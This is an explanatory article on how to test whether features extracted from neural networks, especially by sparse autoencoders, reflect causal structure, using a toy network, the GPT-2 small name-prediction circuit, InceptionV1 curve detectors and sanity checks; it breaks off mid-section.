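# How to tell whether features extracted from a neural network reflect its causal structure

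## Features, interventions and three standards of evidence

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs. Engineers design the training procedure, but training sets the network's internal numbers, and the network can work without anyone understanding them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into decomposition (splitting it into simpler parts), description (proposing what each part does) and validation (testing the proposal). A decomposition is usually presented as a long list of "features", each with a label such as "French text" or "deception", and the list implies that the network computes with them. Researchers disagree about what evidence would support that claim.

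Part of the difficulty is that the field has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes. Many researchers instead work from the assumptions that activations hold the state of a network's internal variables, that successive layers combine those variables in structured "circuits", and that the circuits add up to algorithms a human could follow at some level of description. Even if these assumptions hold for a network, a particular list of features could misidentify its variables.

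### Activations, directions and sparse autoencoders

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer produces a list of d numbers called an activation. This list is also a point in d-dimensional space, which is why researchers talk about directions. A direction is a fixed set of d weights, one for each number in the activation, and the weighted sum of those numbers measures how far the activation extends in that direction.

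The individual numbers, or neurons, make poor units of study despite being the obvious choice, because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no apparent connection. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a polysemantic neuron as one that takes large values on inputs for two distinct concepts, where intervening on those values also affects the model's behaviour for both concepts. Many other definitions leave out this causal condition.

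The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using almost orthogonal directions. A space of d dimensions has room for at most d mutually orthogonal directions, but for far more if they can overlap slightly. These overlaps do little harm as long as few features are active at once. If the hypothesis is right, the features are present in the activations but mixed together, and have to be separated.

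The standard tool for unmixing is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the network they are studying. Its encoder φ turns an activation a into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder ψ rebuilds the activation by adding up directions from a large dictionary in proportion to those strengths. Training looks for the encoder and decoder that minimise, on average over the training activations,

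‖a − ψ(φ(a))‖² + λ‖φ(a)‖₁

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. ‖φ(a)‖₁ is the sum of the absolute feature strengths, so it penalises explanations with many active features. λ sets the size of the penalty.

Neither term refers to the network's later layers or to its output. A low value shows only that a few directions at a time suffice to rebuild the activations. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) classify the result as a sparse basis for the activations, not necessarily the only one. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) report in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* that even autoencoders with accurate reconstructions and few active features often fail to learn features with single, interpretable meanings. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) distinguishes recovering a sparse, plausible decomposition from showing that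 the model uses it. These are separate empirical findings, and only an intervention can establish the second.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the model, such as a direction, and for something in the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. This makes the two easy to confuse. Philosophers call the internal item the vehicle of a representation and the thing it stands for the content. It is safest to use "feature" only for the vehicle, meaning one part of a decomposition, usually a direction with a strength on each input. This definition assumes nothing about what the feature means or whether the network uses it.

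### Reading activations and changing them

Some methods, including probing, only read activations. A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, trained on a layer's activations to predict a property of the input, such as whether a sentence's subject is plural. High accuracy on new inputs shows that the property can be recovered from that layer.

Auto-interpretability scoring starts with an unlabelled feature. A language model reads passages on which the feature is strongly active and writes a short description of it. A model then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in other passages, and the score measures how well those predictions match its actual activity. Researchers label most SAE features using this kind of evidence or the words that the feature's decoder direction points towards. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026)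 lists these practices and adds that activation evidence alone does not establish a causal contribution.

Other methods change an activation and let the rest of the network run as usual. Ablation removes a component by setting it to zero, to its average, or to its value on an unrelated input. If the output changes, something downstream depended on the component.

Activation patching copies an internal value from a run on one input into a run on another. A researcher might run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and on "The Colosseum is in", and copy one layer's activation from the Paris run into the Rome run. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation carried information that settles the answer. (Interchange interventions extend the idea by making the parallel swap in a proposed algorithm and checking whether the two outputs still match.)

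To steer a network, researchers add a multiple of a direction v to the activation h, replacing it with h + αv, and measure how the output changes as α grows. The added vector need not resemble anything that occurs when the network runs normally.

The results of these interventions depend partly on the researcher's choices. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda in which patching results varied with the method of corrupting the input and the metric for the output.

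### Three claims and a network with three units

Results from these methods can support three different claims: that a concept can be read from an activation, that changing the activation can change the output, or that the network uses the concept to compute the output. Papers often conflate these claims, partly because all three are true in the ideal case. Even in a very small network, however, some can be true without the others.

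Let s be 1 if the input has some property and 0 otherwise. The network's hidden state has three units, h = (s, s, 0), and its output is y = h₁ + 2·h₃. On natural inputs, the hidden state is therefore (0, 0, 0) or (1, 1, 0), and the output equals s. Directions 1, 2 and 3 are the axes of h₁, h₂ and h₃.

| | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for s | perfect | perfect | no better than guessing |
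| Ablate to zero when s = 1 | y falls from 1 to 0 | no change | no change |
| Patch from an s = 1 run into an s = 0 run | y rises from 0 to 1 | no change | no change |
| Add 0.5 | y rises by 0.5 | no change | y rises by 1 |

Direction 1 carries s and drives the output. A probe can read s equally well from direction 2, but the output formula gives direction 2 no weight. Direction 3 is always zero on natural inputs, so there is nothing to read from it and ablating it changes nothing. Yet steering along direction 3 changes the output more than steering along any other direction. A researcher who ranked directions by steering effect would put it first and might wrongly conclude that the network uses it to compute y on natural inputs.

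A sparse autoencoder would not settle the matter either. The only non-zero activation in its training data is (1, 1, 0). Using dictionary directions of length one, it can reconstruct this activation from directions 1 and 2, each at strength 1, for a total of 2. It can also use the single diagonal direction between them at strength √2, or about 1.41. The sparsity penalty favours the diagonal because its total is smaller. Ablating the diagonal feature changes y from 1 to 0, so the feature passes a causal test, even though the half of it that lies along direction 2 has no effect on y.

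Ablation can also mislead in the opposite way. Suppose the output rule were y = max(h₁, h₂) instead. With s = 1, ablating either unit alone leaves y at 1 because the other unit is still 1, which could wrongly suggest that neither matters. Patching unit 1 from an s = 1 run into an s = 0 run would still raise y to 1. In the language of causal inference, unit 1 is sufficient for the output but not necessary.

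Something similar happens in real networks. As Hu and colleagues recount, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found in 2024 that after researchers ablate attention heads (components that move information between tokens), later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies between inputs. An intervention can also make a component look more important than it is. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing a certain song region disrupts singing at once, while permanently destroying it causes deficits from which the birds recover, because the sudden silencing also disturbs circuits downstream. The size of an effect therefore depends on both the component and everything that reacts to its loss.

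Toy networks show that information can be readable from a network without being used, and there is also empirical evidence of this in language models. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which language models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require, and in which a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the information mattered to the model's behaviour.

Showing that a network uses a feature requires more than showing an effect. An effect establishes causal relevance (changing this component matters), but not causal role (this component performs this operation). To establish a role, a researcher should state the operation in advance and derive from it where and when the effect should appear, which later quantities should change and how, and which should stay roughly the same. For direction 1 in the small network, the prediction is that y changes one for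 one with h₁ and that h₂ does not change. Predicting only that steering along direction 1 raises y would not distinguish it from direction 3, since steering along direction 3 also raises y.

### Agreement, usefulness and correspondence

Under the agreement standard, a decomposition is supported when it matches findings or concepts that people already accept. For example, neuroscientists have long known of neurons that respond to oriented bars, so finding units for oriented edges in an image network would support the decomposition. A match between a language model's feature and an everyday concept would also support it.

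This standard resembles coherence theories in philosophy. *A Framework for Validating IS Research Based on a Pluralist Account* (2017), a paper on methods in information systems, describes coherence theories of truth as defining truth by consistency with other beliefs rather than by any relation to an external world. Few interpretability researchers would go that far. Their view is closer to the coherence theories of justification associated with Laurence BonJour and Nicholas Rescher, in which fitting with other beliefs is a reason to hold a belief. The usual objection is that beliefs can be consistent with each other without being connected to the world, a point that *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies to the reasoning of language models. The objection applies especially to feature labels, because the people and language models that write them tend to choose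 familiar concepts. Agreement is still some evidence, and a match with an independent finding is stronger evidence than a match with a label written after the fact, because it is less likely to happen by accident.

A decomposition meets the usefulness standard if it helps with a practical task, such as detecting harmful requests or changing a model's behaviour. Pragmatist philosophers such as William James and John Dewey similarly judged ideas by their practical consequences. Joshi and colleagues contrast instrumental adequacy (the explanation serves its purpose) with ontological faithfulness (the explanation describes what is really there). A "deception feature" might help people predict and steer a model even if the model doesn't compute with it. Researchers disagree about whether interpretability needs to aim for more than usefulness.

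In the small network, direction 2 is useful for monitoring s and direction 3 is useful for controlling y, but both are fragile in a way that direction 1 is not. If an unusual input broke the link between units 1 and 2, a monitor reading direction 2 would keep returning a value unrelated to the output, and its excellent performance on ordinary inputs would not have revealed this weakness.

Under the correspondence standard, a decomposition is acceptable only if interventions show that its parts play the claimed role in the network. The name comes from the correspondence theory of truth, on which a belief is true if it matches the facts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a strong version, mechanistic realism, on which the network implements one particular algorithm. A realist who wants to recover that algorithm needs evidence that singles it out, which is hard to get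 because several explanations can pass the same causal tests.

Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists describe a neuron's firing as a single activity for some purposes and as the opening and closing of ion channels for others, and neither description of the mechanism is more correct. Williams and colleagues would likewise judge decompositions of a network by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given research aim. This is a good reason not to demand a single correct level of description, but it does not justify dropping the causal test. Direction 2 in the small network has no role in producing y at any level of description, whatever the research aim.

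### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels (association, intervention and counterfactual) and argued that evidence from one level does not by itself support claims at a higher one. Joshi and colleagues apply this scheme to refusal, which is when a language model declines a harmful request.

At the level of association, a researcher collects prompts, labels each by whether the model refused, and tests whether a layer's internal representation h predicts the label y, that is, whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). A positive result supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. An earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both h and the refusal, in which case h would predict refusal without causing it.

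At the level of intervention, the researcher sets the representation to a chosen value and compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with the baseline p(y). The "do" means that the value is imposed rather than observed. In the small network, observing h₂ = 1 makes it certain that y = 1, but imposing it does not change the probability that y = 1. A positive result for refusal supports the claim that intervening on this representation changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training).

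A counterfactual question is about one case. For example, after a model has complied with a harmful prompt, a researcher may ask what change to the activation would have made it refuse. The answer holds for that run, and extending it to other prompts requires a model of how the network's parts depend on each other.

Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims about language models as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too strong for the simplest cases. A network without random sampling is deterministic, so a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and observe the counterfactual output directly. But a rerun doesn't show that no other pathway would have produced the same output, or that the same explanation applies to other prompts, and people tend to include both in what they mean by "the mechanism".

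The same group annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to measure how often the wording is stronger than the evidence. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, did the initial annotation with human oversight. Each claim was rated for the level of evidence its method can supply and the level its wording implies. A codebook matched phrases to levels. "Predicts" and "is decodable from" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. Of the 185 claims with valid ratings, 99 (53.5%) had wording above their level of evidence. Of these, 76 were one level above, typically activation patching results described in mechanistic terms, and 23 were two levels above, such as probing results reported as "the model encodes X".

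This figure is uncertain. It drops to 47% if 12 claims that were excessive only because of conventional phrasing are recoded. When seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 again, classified the same claims under a fixed prompt, they rated between 34% and 66% of them as excessively worded, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 42%. The models' agreement on the wording level was 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, which is below the threshold of 0.6 set beforehand. Hedging also made no difference to a claim's rating, because the codebook treated "may encode" the same as "encodes".

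The paper is also inconsistent about "encodes". Its codebook puts the word at the counterfactual level, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to other researchers classifies "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. By the checklist's standard, a probing paper that uses the word is not overstating its results.

They warn against citing the gap rate as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy. The warning is fair, because the wording of one paper they used to calibrate the ratings went well beyond its evidence, yet several groups had independently replicated its findings. The pilot supports a narrower conclusion, that a reader cannot take a verb like "encodes" or "represents" as a report of which test the researchers ran, since even the most lenient of the seven models flagged about a third of the claims.

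### What makes a unit monosemantic

The term "monosemantic" is also used loosely. Researchers want features to be monosemantic, with one meaning each, unlike polysemantic neurons, which have several. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes the monosemanticity assumption as the idea that each part found by SAEs will stand for something a human can interpret in isolation, and acknowledges that this is difficult to state precisely.

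*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, finds five criteria in use:

- the unit fires on a coherent set of inputs
- it reliably detects a particular concept
- its behaviour has a short description in ordinary language
- it plays a single causal role in the model's computation
- nobody can split it into smaller components

A unit can pass some of these and fail others. Direction 2 in the small network fires on a coherent set of inputs, detects s without error and can be described in five words ("active when s is 1"), but it has no causal role.

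According to the paper, the criteria serve different purposes. Some provide inconclusive evidence that a unit is monosemantic. Others identify properties that make a unit easy for people to understand, which is desirable but distinct from being monosemantic. Only two conditions are constitutive, meaning that being monosemantic consists in meeting them. First, the unit must correspond to one variable that makes a causal difference to what the model computes. Second, splitting the unit into smaller parts must not yield a better explanation at the researcher's chosen level of detail. The reason is that monosemantic units are supposed to be the parts of a successful decomposition of the network, and a tidy pattern of activation can belong to something the network never uses.

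Other recent work defines the term without any causal condition. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) requires each feature to represent one concept, and treats this as a problem of matching features to concepts. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) calls a unit monosemantic if its activation reliably corresponds to one semantic pattern. Across 40 combinations of dataset, model and SAE, it reports a rank correlation of 0.71 between the stability of units and their monosemanticity in this sense. This strong correlation may help in choosing which features to study, but both measures describe properties of representations, and Direction 2 could score perfectly on both.

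The condition about further decomposition requires more judgement than the condition about causal variables. For example, splitting the diagonal feature that a sparse autoencoder would find in the small network into directions 1 and 2 doesn't help someone who wants to know whether s reaches the output, so for them the feature counts as monosemantic. Someone who plans to edit the network needs the split, because an edit along direction 1 changes the output and an equal edit along direction 2 does not.

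## Agreement with an accepted circuit: name prediction in GPT-2 small

The agreement standard requires an accepted finding to compare new results with, and researchers have few of these for language models. The one they use most explains how GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. They called the task indirect object identification, since "Mary" is the indirect object. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used the circuit as a reference for evaluating SAEs.

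### The circuit

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. At every token, a head compares a query vector with key vectors from that token and the ones before it. The head attends more to tokens whose keys better match the query, and it copies a transformed version of what it attends to. Researchers name heads by layer and number, so head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

A simple algorithm solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one left. Wang and colleagues claim that the circuit implements this algorithm with seven classes of heads ("S" stands for the subject, "John").

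| Class | Heads | Claimed role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | record on "went" that the token before it was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | at the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repetition |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | produce the same signal from the record on "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | at the final "to", pass the signal on and so reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
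| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | copy the name if researchers disable the name movers |

To find these heads, Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. They measured performance by the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, and the model scored the right name higher on 99.3% of prompts.

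Their main tool was path patching, a narrower form of activation patching. They ran the model on a normal prompt and on a copy with three unrelated names, none repeated. Then they replaced one head's output in the normal run with its value from the other run, but only along the direct routes from that head to a chosen target, leaving out routes through other heads. If the logit difference falls, the head was sending the target information used in the task.

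The researchers worked backwards from the output. When the output was the target, patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the name movers, caused large drops. These heads gave "Mary" 59% of their attention on average. A separate test of their weights showed that they copy names in general, with the input name among the top five outputs in over 95% of samples, compared with under 20% for an average head. When the name movers' queries were the target, patching the four S-inhibition heads caused the largest drops. Patching all four together shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" to the first "John".

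Wang and colleagues next traced the circuit back to the duplicate token and induction heads, where they could also test what the signal contained. When they patched in these heads' outputs from sentences with the repeated name in a different place, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When they changed the name but kept its place, the fall was under 8% as large. These heads therefore mostly signal where the repeated name first stood, not which name it was. This comparison gives evidence of a causal role that a drop in logit difference alone doesn't provide, because it separates two hypotheses about what the heads transmit.

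The account also led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by picking the name that isn't repeated, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model give the wrong name a higher probability on 23% of prompts, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

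### How firm the reference is

Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit by replacing the output of each head outside it with that head's average output over three-name prompts built from the same template. This ablation removes the information about which name repeats but keeps whatever is constant across those prompts, such as the fact that a name should come next. The circuit alone produced 87% of the full model's logit difference.

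That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, came even closer to the full model's score. To look for missing parts, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compared their scores. The scores stayed close when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But a search for the worst sets found some that made the scores differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the model has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out. The account also covers only attention heads. The model cannot do the task without the MLPs after the first layer (MLPs are the blocks that process each token separately between attention layers), and the paper doesn't explain what they contribute.

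The 87% also depends on how the ablation was done. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, scored the same circuit with other reasonable procedures. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating the connections outside the circuit instead, which fits the hypothesis better, gave a median score well over 100%, so the circuit gave the right name a larger advantage than the intact model does. Ablating at every token position, not only at those the circuit specifies, lowered the score. Replacing averages with values from single three-name prompts also lowered it, although the difference was not statistically significant when connections were ablated. Scores on individual prompts ranged from below zero to tens of thousands of percent.

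The circuit's score also depends on whether its logit difference is divided by the full model's before or after averaging over prompts. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Dividing first gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by dividing first.

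Miller and colleagues also found higher scores when the repeated name comes first in the sentence ("John and Mary" rather than "Mary and John"). *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for all four circuits that an automatic search found in GPT-2, one for each of four versions of the prompt. The scores were low throughout, but the circuits kept only 5% of the model's connections.

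Different ablations remove different information and therefore test the circuit on different tasks, so these results don't show that the circuit is an illusion. Averaging over three-name prompts preserves the information that the next word should be a name, and the circuit only has to choose which. Setting outputs to zero removes that information too. A difference in task may also explain why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets only 79.7% of such prompts right, when Wang and colleagues found that it prefers the right name 99.3% of the time. Preferring the right name only requires ranking "Mary" above "John", which is easier than ranking "Mary" above every other word.

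The dependence on ablation makes the circuit a less reliable answer key. Miller and colleagues showed this with tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from known programs. Three automatic methods for finding circuits failed to recover the full "ground truth" when it was defined as the connections needed under zero ablation. All three recovered it perfectly when it was defined using the same kind of ablation as the methods themselves. Reproducing earlier circuits is still a common test, and it is the first research question in *IBCircuit* (2026), which proposes a new search method.

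Later work supports parts of the account. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested the grouping of heads without relying on anyone's description of them. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. They swapped weights between every pair of heads in the circuit and measured how well the published classes matched the resulting similarities, on a scale from −1 to 1. The classes scored 0.21, and random groupings averaged −0.28. This supports the grouping but doesn't show that the labels are correct, and at least one label has changed. Head 10.7 was originally classed as a negative name mover, but *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) calls it a copy-suppression head, following work by McDougall and colleagues.

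In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how far the account extends to other models by comparing GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture, which were trained with one recipe and differed from each other only in random seed. For each model, they looked for the smallest set of heads whose outputs at the last token, when copied from a prompt with a different answer, would make the model prefer that answer more than 90% of the time. GPT-2 small needed three heads and the others needed two each, although all six models were at least 98.9% accurate. At a 95% threshold, the models that differed only in seed needed two or three. These counts cover only heads at the last token, so they don't contradict the 26-head circuit. They do suggest that the published list of heads describes one trained model rather than how such models solve the task in general.

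There is good evidence that GPT-2 small tracks which name is repeated, where it appeared and which name is left, and that particular heads carry this information. The evidence for exactly which components belong to the circuit, and for the 87% figure, is much weaker. This matters because Makelov and colleagues later relied on both the variables and the heads.

### Grading sparse autoencoders against the circuit

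An SAE trained on a language model has no built-in answer key. Makelov and colleagues made one from the three attributes that matter in the published account: the indirect object (IO), the subject (S) and which of the two names comes first (Pos). For each value of each attribute they computed a direction. The direction for "the indirect object is Mary", for instance, is the average activation a over prompts where that is true, minus the average over all prompts:

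u(IO = Mary) = E[a | IO = Mary] − E[a]

They then approximated the activation on any prompt as the overall average plus one direction for each attribute:

a ≈ E[a] + u(IO) + u(S) + u(Pos)

The result is called a supervised dictionary because the attributes were known in advance. The researchers computed one for each of several groups of heads in the circuit and used its scores as a benchmark for SAEs trained on the same activations. The task-specific SAEs were trained only on name-prediction prompts, and the general-purpose ones on OpenWebText, a large collection of web text.

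Makelov and colleagues first tested how well a dictionary's reconstructions approximate the activations. They replaced the activations with the reconstructions and measured how much of the logit difference remained. They also ran the reverse test, replacing the activations with the average activation plus the part that the dictionary failed to reconstruct. If the reconstruction contains everything relevant to the task, performance should then fall as far as it does when the activations are replaced with the average alone.

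The second test measured control. With the supervised dictionary, changing the indirect object from Mary to Anna means subtracting u(IO = Mary) and adding u(IO = Anna). The edit succeeds if the model predicts the same next word as it does when given the activation from a real prompt with Anna in Mary's place. An SAE may have no single feature for "Mary", so Makelov and colleagues let a search algorithm pick a few features to remove or add, usually two in total. They also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed. Without this check, an SAE with one feature for every combination of names and order could pass by replacing the whole reconstruction, even though it had not separated the attributes.

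The third test measured interpretability. Makelov and colleagues compared the prompts on which a feature was active with sets of prompts defined by the attributes, such as all those where the indirect object is Mary. They scored each match by F1, which is high only if the feature is active on most of the set and on little else. They then repeated the control test with features chosen by these scores, since edits based on the labels should work if the labels describe what the features do.

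The supervised dictionaries did well on all three tests. Task-specific SAEs of the standard design reconstructed the activations well enough for the model to do the task, but general-purpose ones did not. Even the task-specific ones were clearly worse than the supervised dictionaries at control, and the general-purpose ones were worse still. Two newer designs came close to the supervised dictionaries when trained on the task, especially when the search could use any feature regardless of its label. These were the gated SAE, which computes separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, and the top-k SAE, which keeps only the k strongest features. Many features, including some in general-purpose SAEs, had F1 scores above 0.8. As a baseline, Makelov and colleagues trained an SAE whose dictionary directions stayed at their random starting values, and it did much worse on the editing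 test.

The success of the task-specific SAEs is less impressive because their training prompts vary in little besides the names, their order, the places and the objects. Researchers exploring an unfamiliar behaviour don't know which prompts would isolate it, so they would need general-purpose SAEs, which performed poorly here. Such SAEs also did badly in a smaller experiment by the same group, who trained top-k SAEs on the full pre-training data of a small story-writing model and tested them on a different task. Editing as many as eight features did not match the effect of the supervised directions.

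The SAEs also failed in two more specific ways, the first of which was feature occlusion. The queries of head 10.0 contain both names, and removing either one changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Yet across a wide range of training settings, the SAEs found a feature with an F1 of at least 0.5 for up to 85% of the indirect objects but at most 10% of the subjects. The directions for indirect objects are slightly longer than those for subjects. When Makelov and colleagues shrank them, the SAEs found more of the subjects, which suggests that larger features crowd out smaller ones during training.

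The second failure was over-splitting. Pos has only two values, but the SAEs divided it among ten or more features, each active on a small, seemingly arbitrary subset of prompts. These features were more alike across random seeds and datasets than expected by chance, so overfitting is not the whole explanation. Makelov and colleagues illustrated another possible explanation with a toy model, in which activations came from two random clouds of points. An SAE with many features could reach a lower training loss than the ideal two-feature dictionary, at any strength of the sparsity penalty and even with unlimited data. The training objective can therefore favour splitting even when the data has no finer structure to capture.

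### Missing curve detectors in InceptionV1

Earlier work on image networks provides a different kind of reference. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers studied features and circuits in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, before they studied circuits in language models. InceptionV1's best-understood units include a family of neurons that each respond most strongly to curves of a particular orientation. For some orientations, no one had found a neuron.

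Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained an SAE on the part of the network where curve neurons are concentrated. Using the method of the original studies, she showed the network synthetic curves of many orientations and radii. Some SAE features closely matched known neurons, and others responded to orientations in the gaps between them. The SAE split one neuron, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, mainly into two single-curve features and one that still responded to both. A stronger sparsity penalty weakened the feature that responded to both and strengthened the single-curve features.

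This is a better use of agreement than matching a familiar label. The gaps made it possible to predict which orientations the new features should prefer, and the SAE's training objective included nothing about curves. But all the evidence is about what activates the features. Gorton did not intervene on them, so the results don't show whether later layers use the new directions. A direction that combines two neighbouring curve neurons might respond most to an orientation between theirs even if the network never uses that combination.

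Gorton called the paper a very early report and presented examples, not a systematic survey. InceptionV1's layers divide into parallel branches, and she trained the SAE on a single branch because she assumed each feature would stay within one. She later corrected this assumption after further experiments showed that many features spread across branches, although curve detectors were among the most concentrated. The features in the paper are still valid, but SAEs trained on one branch will miss others. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continued this work and reported more examples of features spread across layers.

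### When agreement counts as evidence

A mismatch with an accepted finding can reveal a real failure. The missing subject names are the clearest case. Removing the subject information from head 10.0 changes the output, so the SAEs missed something the network uses. Low reconstruction error would not have revealed this.

Other mismatches are harder to interpret. If an SAE splits Pos into ten features, the SAE may be at fault, or the two-valued attribute may be too simple a description of what GPT-2 small represents. Makelov and colleagues allow for both, and they acknowledge that imposing the attributes is a central limitation of their method. If the accepted description is wrong, a method that finds the correct one will be marked down. Haklay and colleagues found a possible example when they graded an AI research agent against published circuits. The literature described one head in another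 model, Pythia-160M, as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary passages, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

A match can be misleading because researchers can keep adjusting a method until it produces one. If each version of a method has a 10% chance of matching the accepted finding by accident, the chance of at least one accidental match in 20 independent versions is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Makelov and colleagues turned to newer SAE designs, and to a better way of choosing SAEs for control, after the standard design struggled with the control test. They allowed the top-k SAEs in that test three active features at a time, the same number as in the supervised dictionary. This makes the comparison fair, but researchers studying an unexplored task would not know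 to choose three. The results are therefore stronger evidence that a suitable SAE exists for this task than that researchers could recognise one for another task.

Measuring agreement also doesn't evaluate features that nobody expected. The interpretability test compared features only with sets built from the three attributes, so it could not identify a feature for a fourth variable. Wang and colleagues, for example, found negative name movers, which are heads that lower the score of the right answer. The three-step algorithm doesn't call for such heads, so a grader who accepted only what it predicts would have marked them as errors, even though path patching showed that they affect the output.

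Coherentists reply that a single agreement may be weak, but several independent findings that agree support one another, just as witnesses who have never met are more credible when they tell the same story. Suppose a result is three times as likely if an account is right as if it is wrong. Starting from even odds, one such result raises the probability that the account is right to 75%, and a second, independent one raises it to 90%. If the second result only repeats the first, the probability stays at 75%.

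So the reply works only to the extent that the findings could have disagreed. The weight-swapping test could have disagreed. It used the same model and task but didn't use attention patterns or anyone's labels, and the published classes might have scored no better than random ones. The supervised dictionaries are also partly independent of the account they came from. Makelov and colleagues took the three attributes from Wang and colleagues, but three directions per prompt might not have been enough to rebuild the activations and control the answer. They tried other attributes and found none that worked better. This supports the original account more than any score for an SAE does.

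The explanations of the name-prediction heads from Haklay and colleagues' agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, often matched the published ones, but this agreement is not independent confirmation. When asked without any experimental results, the model could reproduce the circuit from memory, including individual head numbers. Its analysis did not include this fact, so the lack of independence could have gone unnoticed. The agent did also use its experimental results, since its accuracy fell sharply once they were more than 70% noise.

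Findings can also have the same limitation even when none is based on another. Gorton's features fit well with the known curve neurons, but her evidence for this comes from measuring responses to images, and more measurements of that kind would not show whether the network uses the new features. One way to test that would be to ablate a new feature and check whether later units respond less to curves at its orientation.

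## Random controls for sparse autoencoder scores

Most behaviours of language models have no accepted circuit, so researchers usually judge SAEs by scores that don't require one. These scores measure how well a dictionary rebuilds activations, how well short descriptions predict when its features are active, or how well a few features can detect a concept or change an answer. Researchers often take a good score as a sign that the SAE has found features the network learned. They can check this by computing the same score in a case where little or nothing was learned. Makelov and colleagues did this on a small scale with a dictionary of random directions, which was much worse than trained dictionaries at editing names. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a broader set of controls in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, and some of the gaps were much smaller.

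### Recovering 3,200 known features

They began with synthetic activations, for which they knew the right dictionary. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding up a few of them:

x = Σᵢ bᵢ cᵢ fᵢ

Here fᵢ is a feature's direction, bᵢ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is its strength. On average, 20 features were active at once. In one setting, all features were equally likely to be active. In the other, which is closer to real dictionaries, the probabilities ranged from about 1 in 16 to about 1 in 300,000.

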